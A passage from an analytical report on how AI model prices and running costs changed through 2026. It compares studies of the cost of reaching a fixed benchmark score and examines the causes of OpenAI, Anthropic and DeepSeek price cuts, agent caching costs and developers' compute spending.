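Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One would expect this difference if open-weight developers choose their training data partly with the public tests in mind.

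Analysts disagree about how much of this catching up is due to distillation. Ho thinks heavy distillation would make it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, instead credits Kimi K3 to Moonshot's success in scaling up data, algorithms, architecture, tools and training environments. The two accounts may overlap, because Moonshot's data could include text from stronger models.

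Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, which limits what Moonshot could have learned from Fable 5.1. Reflection needed almost four weeks to pretrain Beam and another four for its main round of reinforcement learning. On a similar schedule, Moonshot would have had to start almost immediately to pretrain a model on Fable 5.1's outputs and release it in time. It could more easily have used those outputs late in training, or learned from older models throughout. The lag also measures time rather than compute, so a short lag doesn't show that the follower used less compute than the leader.

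## What users paid for a fixed benchmark score

Users of AI models pay for answers rather than for training compute. By most estimates, the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen several-fold a year. But published rates range from less than 2× to 900× a year, largely because researchers measure the price of different things.

### Following the cheapest model

To track the price of a fixed capability, a researcher chooses a benchmark score and fits a line through the prices of the cheapest models that reach it at each date. Trend lines for training compute use the same method.

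In March 2025, Epoch AI published a set of such series for six benchmarks. One starts with GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. These models in turn became the cheapest way to match it:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
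| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line shows the price falling 40× a year. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 14 months, when the price fell almost 300-fold. Over the next seven months it fell by 8%. The first and last prices give a rate of about 27× a year. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts at $53, above GPT-4's price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

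Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and score. The slowest decline, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on the MMLU exam, is based on six models over 19 months. The fastest, for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models over seven months. The price fell 63-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, so the 900× rate is an extrapolation that depends on prices falling at about that pace for another five months.

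Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest price declines were all recent and might not last. In 2026, it added that the study doesn't account for the longer outputs of reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Token prices alone can mislead, because a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens to reach the same answer. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the cheapest provider's token price by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The token prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, come from archived Artificial Analysis pages. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, practice papers for a mathematics competition called AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs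 in real software. The data include 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × date

The logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₁ describes how much more a better score costs, and β₂ describes how the cost of the same score changes over time. With natural logarithms and dates in years, a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 each year. This approach uses models at every score, while a threshold series uses only the cheapest model above one score.

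The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost:

| Benchmark | Yearly decline, main sample | 90% interval | Yearly decline, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.8× |
| AIME | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 7.0× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 1.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues report that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified includes values below 1×, which would mean that the price rose.

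Leaving out the beaten models makes the price decline steeper. An expensive early model stays in the sample because nothing before it was better, while an equally expensive later model with the same score drops out. The steeper decline is the relevant one for a buyer who always looks for the best deal. The last column is closer to the price trend for models in general. Developers may have optimised many of those models for speed or for skills that these tests don't measure.

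Several differences could explain why these rates are mostly far below Epoch AI's. Counting tokens raises the measured cost of recent reasoning models. The data start a year later, so they miss the first price falls after GPT-4. They also include nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, so a few unusual releases have less effect on the trend.

How fast the cost falls also depends on the score chosen. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA Diamond results into score ranges, the cost fell 31× a year in the highest range and only 1.7× in the lowest. Epoch AI started each series with a well-known model's score, often one close to the best available at the time, and the cost of reaching such scores seems to fall fastest.

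### Competition, hardware and the rest

Price cuts caused by competition end when markups can't shrink any further, but better technology can keep reducing costs. A forecast therefore depends on how much of the decline came from each. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by using the prices of open-weight models as a stand-in for cost, since markups on those models should be low. If overall prices fell faster than open-weight prices, they attribute the difference to competition.

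They then divide out the estimated 30% yearly fall in chip prices, which would make computation 1.43 times cheaper. For the main samples, the calculation looks like this:

| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly decline, open and closed models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Yearly decline, open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Share attributed to competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Share attributed to hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
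| What remains | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The last three rows multiply to the first. SWE-bench Verified is missing because Epoch AI had tested almost no open-weight models on it.

The competition figures are hard to take literally because the effect is 1.2× on one benchmark and 2.5× on the other. A provider charges the same price per token for chemistry and mathematics questions, so falling markups should affect both benchmarks similarly. Closed models may have improved more at mathematics or become cheaper to use for it. The gap could also be noise, since the 90% intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap on both benchmarks.

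Open-weight prices are also an imperfect stand-in for cost. If hosting companies' margins shrank between early 2024 and late 2025, competition also caused part of the decline in open-weight prices. Hosts also differ in speed. Discussing an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed that many hosts set prices for a fast service, and hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would reduce the problem.

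The hardware step depends on a single outside estimate. Providers don't replace all their chips every year, and chip rents depend on demand as well as performance. The remainder on GPQA Diamond would be 2.3× if the cost of computation had halved every year, and 4.6× if it had stayed the same.

The earlier analysis removed the effect of hardware in a different way. Gundlach and colleagues compared what hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new open-weight models, so all the prices reflected the same generation of hardware. A regression gave a decline of 3× to 4× a year, while following the cheapest model in each of three score ranges gave about 12×. The regression supports a remainder of about 3×, but the difference between the two results shows how much the answer depends on the method, even with the same data.

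Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study in which energy efficiency improved 3.1× from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that is the total for two years, it is only about 1.8× a year, which supports a lower rate than theirs. Their own rate after removing the effect of hardware applies only to the models that offered the best deals. For all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the same calculation gives 0.85×, which means that running costs at a given score rose slightly.

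### What the remaining 3× contains

The paper calls the remainder algorithmic progress, meaning every technical improvement outside the hardware. This includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, longer training of small models, and better serving methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. It also includes training that teaches a model to reason in fewer words, because the calculation uses the cost of a whole benchmark run.

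Better pretraining contributes to this when it lets a smaller model reach the same score. By the square-root rule, a pretraining gain of 3× a year would cut serving costs by a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of 1.9 for everything else on the list. Pretraining would have to improve about 10× a year to account for the whole 3.2×.

The remainder can also miss pretraining gains that developers use to train stronger models instead of smaller ones. So 3× a year is a reasonable estimate of how fast the best-value open-weight models got cheaper to run for technical reasons other than hardware, but it shouldn't be used to check estimates of training efficiency.

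### The best models got more expensive to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that, over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model at the time rose by 3× to 18× a year, depending on the benchmark. If the price of a fixed amount of model use falls tenfold, but setting the next record takes a hundred times as much use, that record costs ten times as much as the last one. Some runs of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting.

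Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the progress on benchmarks users have paid for through higher running costs. They reversed their regression to measure how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then holding it fixed. On GPQA Diamond, scores in the main sample rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but by only 0.68 at a fixed cost. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

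That result is less solid than it sounds. With all models included, the share falls from 48% to 39%. Among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost made no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to show much. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, holding cost fixed removed only about 15–20% of progress in the main sample. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly making each use more expensive. A spending limit mattered little on AIME, where models that cost $0.10 to run matched scores that had cost $1.00 three months earlier.

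### Will reasoning stay expensive?

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but pays for a long answer every time someone asks for one. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), argues that recent progress has shifted costs from training models to running them. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training. Most of the improvement came from letting the model reason for much longer, in one example about 30 times as long.

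Ord also estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a reasoning model's AIME score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much reasoning or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Such a large increase in reinforcement learning was practical while it was a tiny part of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds costs with every user and every question.

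In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It is more skeptical of the figure of 10,000, which comes from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and expects that developers have since improved at reinforcement learning. Its main objection is that high running costs don't last. For example, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach a score on the FrontierMath benchmark that GPT-5.2 matched eight months later with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. At that pace, the cost would fall about fivefold a year. Each token cost more, so all of the saving came from shorter reasoning, and a series of token prices would have shown a price increase.

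Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a fixed benchmark score generally falls 5× to 10× a year. If an AI system could first do some job for $50,000, the faster rate would bring the cost down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI expects the decline to slow eventually, because very small models may never be able to do some kinds of work. It also says heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the decline measured on benchmarks would be faster than the real one.

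Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since Ord is mostly describing the cost of new capabilities and Epoch AI the cost of existing ones. Companies that can wait a year for a new capability benefit from the decline in price, while those that need it as soon as it appears have to pay the initial price, which has been rising.

Whether the rising price is a problem depends on what users get for the money. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that newer models use more compute partly because they do bigger jobs. Suppose this year's best model can do a two-hour job for $5 and next year's can do a twenty-hour job for $50. The cost per job has risen tenfold, but a person would also charge ten times as much for the longer job, so the model is still as good a deal. Redwood Research suspects that most of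 the progress in 2025 was of this kind, although the data in its illustration are invented.

This can't explain the rising costs on GPQA Diamond, where the record-setting models cost more to run on the same questions. Ord's concern therefore looks stronger for hard exam questions than for long software tasks, where a higher cost may come with more work done.

### Prices in 2026

Newer data suggest that the lowest cost of reaching a given score has kept falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost of a fixed score fell by 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. It fell faster for mathematics (16× to 19×) than for games and puzzles (7× to 10×).

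In the most striking example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At 13× a year, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, so this example is far from typical.

Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows as a score gets older. The cost falls 75× a year when a model first reaches the score, and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. The first model may also be unnecessarily expensive. Either way, a study that concentrates on new scores will find a much faster decline than one on old scores, which probably explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's first study and *The Price of Progress*.

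A shorter price series uses an index of several benchmarks instead of one. According to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, the cheapest model at one level of the Artificial Analysis index cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Converting this to an annual rate would be unwise, as it would be for Epoch AI's figure of 900×.

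Economists who look at the whole market find much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated each model's capability from 64 benchmarks and calculated how list prices per token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, these prices fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7×, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. From January to July 2026, they didn't fall, although the interval includes a modest decline.

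Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including overpriced models that few people use, so it doesn't track the cost of the cheapest model. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, prices at equal capability fell about 7× a year unweighted and about 22× when weighted by tokens used, though both estimates are very uncertain. The index also ignores savings from shorter answers. Zhu also tried to measure the cost per completed task and found no clear decline. But the token counts all came from the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so this is a weak test of the 13× figure.

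The result also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that their answers had leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one method of handling measurement error, it reduced the yearly price decline from 59% to 32%. Average capability still rose by about as much, but a step up the revised scale corresponded to only about half the difference in price, so the same improvement counted for less in the index.

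Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found a decline between these extremes. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, the price of a given capability fell by about 70% a year from February 2024 to October 2026.

| Source | Period | What it follows | Yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to early 2025 | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 9× to 900× |
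| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | 5× to 10× |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 13× |
| Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | Token price at equal capability, one marketplace | 3.3× |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average list price per token at equal capability | 1.7× |

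The rates of 5× to 13× are the most relevant for someone who has a well-defined task and is willing to test new models. They would be too optimistic for a company that buys at list prices and rarely switches. None of the series shows whether a model is cheap to run or its developer is selling it at a loss. Zhu warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may keep list prices far from costs.

In both market-wide studies, nearly all of the price decline comes from new models. In Zhu's data, the price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Zhang and colleagues report that developers of closed models changed a version's price in fewer than 5% of months. Many customers move to newer models, and a leading version on OpenRouter typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. In translation, however, leading versions keep their share of use, so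 translation customers may be missing most of the savings.

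## The price cuts of 2026 and their causes

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice cut the prices of models that were already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic also released several new versions at lower prices than the ones they replaced. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives a timeline of the changes, from which these prices per million tokens come:

| Date | Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Independent evidence on capability |
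|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, repriced | $1 → $0.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 | $6 → $1.20 | Same model |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, repriced for three months | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.40 | $30 → $20 | Same model |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | $10 | $1 → $0.25 | $50 | 53 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $0.40 → $0.20 | $20 → $10 | About the same as before |
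| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $0.02 → $0.01 | $1.20 → $0.50 | Lower than before |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $0.50 → $0.20 | $25 → $20 | 58 on the Artificial Analysis index |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.20 → $0.10 | $10 | One user's view: close to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 |

Individual cases like these can show that a cause is possible, and sometimes rule one out, but they can't show how common it is, partly because a list of price cuts leaves out the increases. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output, double the price of GPT-5.4. According to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026), it was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, so here new pretraining came with a higher price. GPT-6 Sol costs half as much as its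 predecessor did in August, but only 20% less than GPT-5.4 for input and a third less for output.

### The bill for one long job

The price of cached input matters more than it may seem to, because an AI agent rereads its history at every step and the provider bills most of that at the cached rate. Suppose an agent takes 68 steps and adds 4,400 tokens to its history at each one, two thirds of them new input and one third output. It finishes with a history of about 300,000 tokens, but it has reread about 10 million along the way. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, that job costs:

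| | Tokens | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 10 million | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| New input | 0.2 million | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Output | 0.1 million | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Total | | $8.50 | $4.80 |

The bill falls by 44%, although input and output prices fell by only 20%. These totals leave out the extra charge for writing text to the cache. *Claude Opus 5.5* (Vonk, 2026) lists cache writes at $6.25 per million tokens for Opus 5 and $5 for Opus 5.5. If the agent writes all its new input to the cache, the totals become $8.75 and $5.00, and the saving is still 43%.

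Rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an agent that takes twice as many steps rereads about four times as much. Opus 5.5 is 50% cheaper for that longer job. The saving approaches 60% as cached input makes up more of the bill. Someone who asks a single short question saves only 20%.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut only the cached rate. The same job costs $17.00 on Fable 5 and $9.50 on Fable 5.1, again a 44% saving, but anyone comparing only input and output prices would miss it. Woolf estimates the saving at 70–75%, reasoning that cache reads make up 96–99% of a coding agent's token expenditure. In the job above, they make up 97% of the tokens but only 59% of the cost on Fable 5, so Woolf's estimate seems too high unless the agent rereads far more than this one does.

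It is unclear why Anthropic could charge less for Fable's cached input. It may have found a way to store less data per token, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash, or it may just have accepted a lower markup.

The cost of a task can also rise even when list prices don't change. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token.

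### Luna: the same model for a fifth of the price

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after introducing it, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already trained Luna, so better pretraining can't explain the cut unless the company replaced Luna with a different model under the same name, and nothing suggests that it did.

OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits improvements to the models, to the systems that run them, and to the software that connects them to tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote low-level programs that run on the chips, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. In *30th July 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's engineers, in which Sol looked for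 calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, so that chips spent less time idle.

If the two gains are separate, together they reduce serving cost by about 30%, or a factor of 1.4. The price fell by a factor of 5, so a factor of about 3.5 is not explained by OpenAI's figures.

The prices of the other GPT-5.6 models make the serving explanation look even less complete. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and left the price of Sol unchanged, although better serving software should make all three models cheaper to run. The savings OpenAI described are roughly enough to explain Terra's price cut, but not all of Luna's.

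If the 30% saving applied to Luna and its new price still covers its serving cost, then that cost before the price cut was at most about 29 cents for every dollar OpenAI charged. So either OpenAI had been charging at least 3.5 times its serving cost, or it now sells Luna at a loss, or it found large savings that it hasn't described. The first seems most likely for a small model that OpenAI priced before it knew how strong the competition would be.

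There is good evidence that competition affected the size of the cut. OpenAI published a chart of model quality against cost per task, and Woolf points out that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro on that chart without the cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* also presents the cut as a response to Chinese prices. The cut is best described as a repricing driven by competition, with a smaller contribution from serving methods.

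The cut also shows how much one business decision can affect a measured trend. OpenAI says Luna performs comparably to the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task, which implies that the price fell about 17-fold in a year. At its original price, Luna would have been equally capable but cost about 30% as much as those models, a 3.3-fold fall.

### GPT-6 Sol and Luna: half price, but no better

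In September, OpenAI replaced both models with new versions at half the price or less. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs 50%*, reports that the company attributed the cuts to improvements in inference (running the models) and caching, and confirmed that the new prices were permanent. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained both new models with methods similar to those used for GPT-6 Astra. With better caching, more of a customer's input also qualifies for the lower cached rate, so bills can fall by more than the list prices did.

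The size of the cut depends on the starting date. OpenAI compared the price of GPT-6 Sol with its predecessor's temporary August price. Compared with June, less than three months earlier, Sol's input price was 60% lower and its output price two thirds lower. Luna's input price fell to a tenth of its June level and its output price to a twelfth.

OpenAI reported that both models were also better than their predecessors, and that Sol made about half as many factual mistakes as its predecessor on a test built from conversations in which users had flagged errors. But Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that the only independent measurement available on launch day showed no improvement for Sol and a decline for Luna. Woolf also calls GPT-6 Sol a dud. If that measurement is right, Sol offered about the same capability for half the price, and Luna's price cut overstates how much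 cheaper its predecessor's capability became.

OpenAI attributes the price cut to serving but doesn't reveal whether the new models are smaller than the old ones. If they are the same size, better serving methods or a lower markup must account for the whole cut. If they are smaller, training could have contributed too. How much each factor contributed is unknown.

A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same input and output prices and half the price for cached input. Woolf found it comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much for input and output and ten times as much for cached input. The long job in the earlier example would cost $17.00 on Astra and $2.40 on GPT-6.1 Sol. If the two models are equally good, the price of that capability fell sevenfold in the 26 days between their releases.

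That condition is far from certain, because Woolf's judgement comes from personal use, and a user can easily miss a difference that shows up only on hard tasks. The cause is also unknown. A week is probably too short to pretrain a model of this class, since Reflection needed almost four weeks for Beam. OpenAI may have improved GPT-6 Sol through post-training, or it may have been training a better model for some time and released it when ready.

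### Opus 5.5: cheaper on one setting, more expensive on another

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the model's running cost 40% below that of Opus 5 and describes its performance as mostly equal to Fable 5.1's. Woolf quotes another line from the announcement, that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve". This is the most direct claim about serving cost that came with any of these cuts. A smaller model would need less compute, but shorter number formats or a more efficient cache would also reduce it, and Anthropic didn't say which of these it used.

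Part of the 40% saving comes from using fewer tokens. For work without caching, the price cut alone saves 20%, so the model would have to use 25% fewer tokens to reach 40%. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) attributes much of the saving to a lower default effort setting. Users can choose how much effort the model puts into a task, and Anthropic changed the default from high to medium.

That setting greatly affects cost. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 used about 119,000 tokens per task at maximum effort, compared with 73,000 for Opus 5. At each model's output price, that is $2.38 per task for Opus 5.5 and $1.83 for Opus 5, so the new model cost more despite its lower price per token. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 matched Opus 5's best score for a little over a fifth of the cost.

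Lower prices can't explain all of that saving. Even a bill made up entirely of cached input would have fallen by only 60%, so Opus 5.5 must also have used at most about half as many tokens. The comparison somewhat favors Opus 5.5, because it pits Opus 5.5 at a medium setting against the other model at its maximum, where a model may use many extra tokens to gain its last few points. But a customer who needs that score pays about 80% less than before.

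At maximum effort, customers get more capability for their money instead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the model a score of 58 at a cost of $5.98 per task. Fable 5.1 scored 53 at $7.63 on a slightly earlier version of the index, so Opus 5.5 scored higher and cost about 22% less. Anthropic attributes its lower bills to a model that is cheaper to serve and uses fewer tokens per task. The lower default effort accounts for part of the reduction in tokens.

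### DeepSeek: a higher price for a better small model

DeepSeek's low prices put pressure on the American companies, but DeepSeek didn't keep cutting the price of its own small model, V4 Flash. Woolf gives its April price as $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. The version released at the end of July still cost $0.28 for an amount of output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*. The new version entered Arena.ai's crowdsourced ranking for front-end coding ahead of Opus 4.8. A list of price cuts would miss this improvement because the price per token stayed the same.

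In September, DeepSeek raised the price of its small model. A price table in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) lists V4.1-Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output, and twice as much at peak hours. Even off-peak, its output costs more than double what V4 Flash output cost in April.

But V4.1-Flash can also replace V4-Pro, the larger model it roughly matched before post-training. V4-Pro costs $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output off-peak, so a customer who switches pays 4.4 times less for input and 3.3 times less for output. These savings are roughly in line with the sixfold and threefold falls in active parameters, so lower running costs could explain most of the price difference.

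This is the only case here where outsiders can trace a lower price to a cheaper model, because DeepSeek publishes its designs. DeepSeek made the model cheaper partly by improving training. OpenAI or Anthropic may have done something similar with their September models, but they don't publish the parameter counts needed to check.

DeepSeek's peak price also shows that price and serving cost are different. The model needs the same number of operations at any hour, but DeepSeek charges more at busy times because demand for its limited computing capacity is higher. Providers also charge more for speed. Anthropic charges twice as much for a version of Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast, and OpenAI does the same for GPT-5.6 Sol.

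### Competition and profit margins

The cuts came close together. xAI released Grok 4.7 on a Monday in September, promoting its performance for the price, and lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours (Mills, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, 2026). On the Tuesday, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna about 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, according to *OpenAI cuts API prices in half* (The News International, 2026). A company can change a price or bring forward an announcement in 90 minutes, but it can't develop a model that quickly. The timing is therefore good evidence of rivalry, but we can infer little from it about what the models cost to run.

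Chinese open-weight models were an important part of this competition. In the week of the September releases, V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, after its use rose by 172%. At the start of August, Axios had described Anthropic as the clearest holdout from the price war. A month later, Anthropic cut the cached rate for its most expensive public model, and three weeks after that it cut all of Opus's main prices. The timing is consistent with a response to competitors, although Anthropic may have planned both releases before the price war began.

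Temporary prices are easier to interpret. Google is selling Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash at $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until the end of 2026. Both prices will then double, but the cost of running the models won't. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reports that the introductory price of another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was due to rise on 1 December to $4 for input and $20 for output, exactly the prices of Opus 5.5. Two companies with different models and chips are unlikely to have identical costs, so at least one of them probably set its price with the other's in mind.

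If companies cut prices to compete, their profit margins should shrink unless their costs fall as quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will have enough usage to pay for training without very high margins. This shows OpenAI is willing to accept thinner margins, but not how thin they are. Mills also describes margin pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic but gives no figures.

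Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell in the third quarter, but the price cuts can have caused only a small part of that fall, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter and Fable 5.1 for the last 30. Fourth-quarter figures would better show how the cuts affected margins.

### How much could pretraining have contributed?

OpenAI and Anthropic credited serving, caching and fewer tokens for their price cuts, and neither credited more efficient pretraining. This is only weak evidence that pretraining didn't contribute, because developers keep their training methods secret and customers have little reason to care about them. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve would also be true if better pretraining had let the company use a smaller model.

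GPT-6 Sol came out 88 days after OpenAI first announced GPT-5.6 Sol, and its input price was 60% lower. If pretraining becomes 3× as efficient each year, it improves by a factor of 1.3 in 88 days. By the square-root rule, that would reduce serving cost by only about 12%. Even at 10× a year, the reduction would be about 24%.

Pretraining gains at the usual rates are therefore too slow to explain most of a cut this large in one summer. They may have contributed more if OpenAI pretrained the older model long before announcing it, so that the new one benefited from much more than 88 days of progress, or if OpenAI used better training to make an unusually small model instead of a more capable one. Neither possibility applies to Luna's cut in July, which was the largest.

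### Cheaper tokens and higher spending

Customers can spend more on AI models even as prices fall. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which developers can use models from many providers. According to Vercel's figures, reproduced by Woolf, the average cost per token on this gateway fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level by October. Total spending rose over the same months, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April, the increase that would have kept spending constant.

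The average cost per token falls when developers cut prices, but also when customers move to smaller models or when a larger share of their tokens comes from the cache. On Opus 5, the 68-step job costs about $0.83 per million tokens on average. A job twice as long costs about $0.66 per million, because the agent rereads more tokens from the cache, at a lower price. The average falls by about 20% with no change in prices, even though the total cost of the job more than triples, from $8.50 to about $27. Some of the decline on Vercel's gateway may reflect agents working on longer tasks.

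Woolf attributes the higher spending to models improving faster than they are getting cheaper, so people find more work for them. Mills reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, also told its clients that lower costs per token were increasing both use and total spending. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which a technology makes a resource cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Vercel's gateway may also have gained customers since April, which would raise total spending even if spending per customer stayed the same.

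## Where the savings went: training budgets and the strongest models

Developers' spending has risen along with their customers'. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute grows about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

These totals include the cost of serving customers, which could rise sharply with use even if a company stopped improving its models. To find out whether efficiency gains went into stronger models, we have to separate that cost from spending on research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and the final training run that produces a released model.

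### Most of the money goes to R&D

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion it spent on compute in the first half of the year went to R&D, and that less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers. Epoch AI has a similar breakdown for 2025, based on press reports. Together they give this picture:

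| Anthropic | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion | More than $4.5 billion |
| Serving compute | $2.7 billion | Less than $3.0 billion |
| Serving compute per dollar of revenue | 60 cents | Less than 19 cents |

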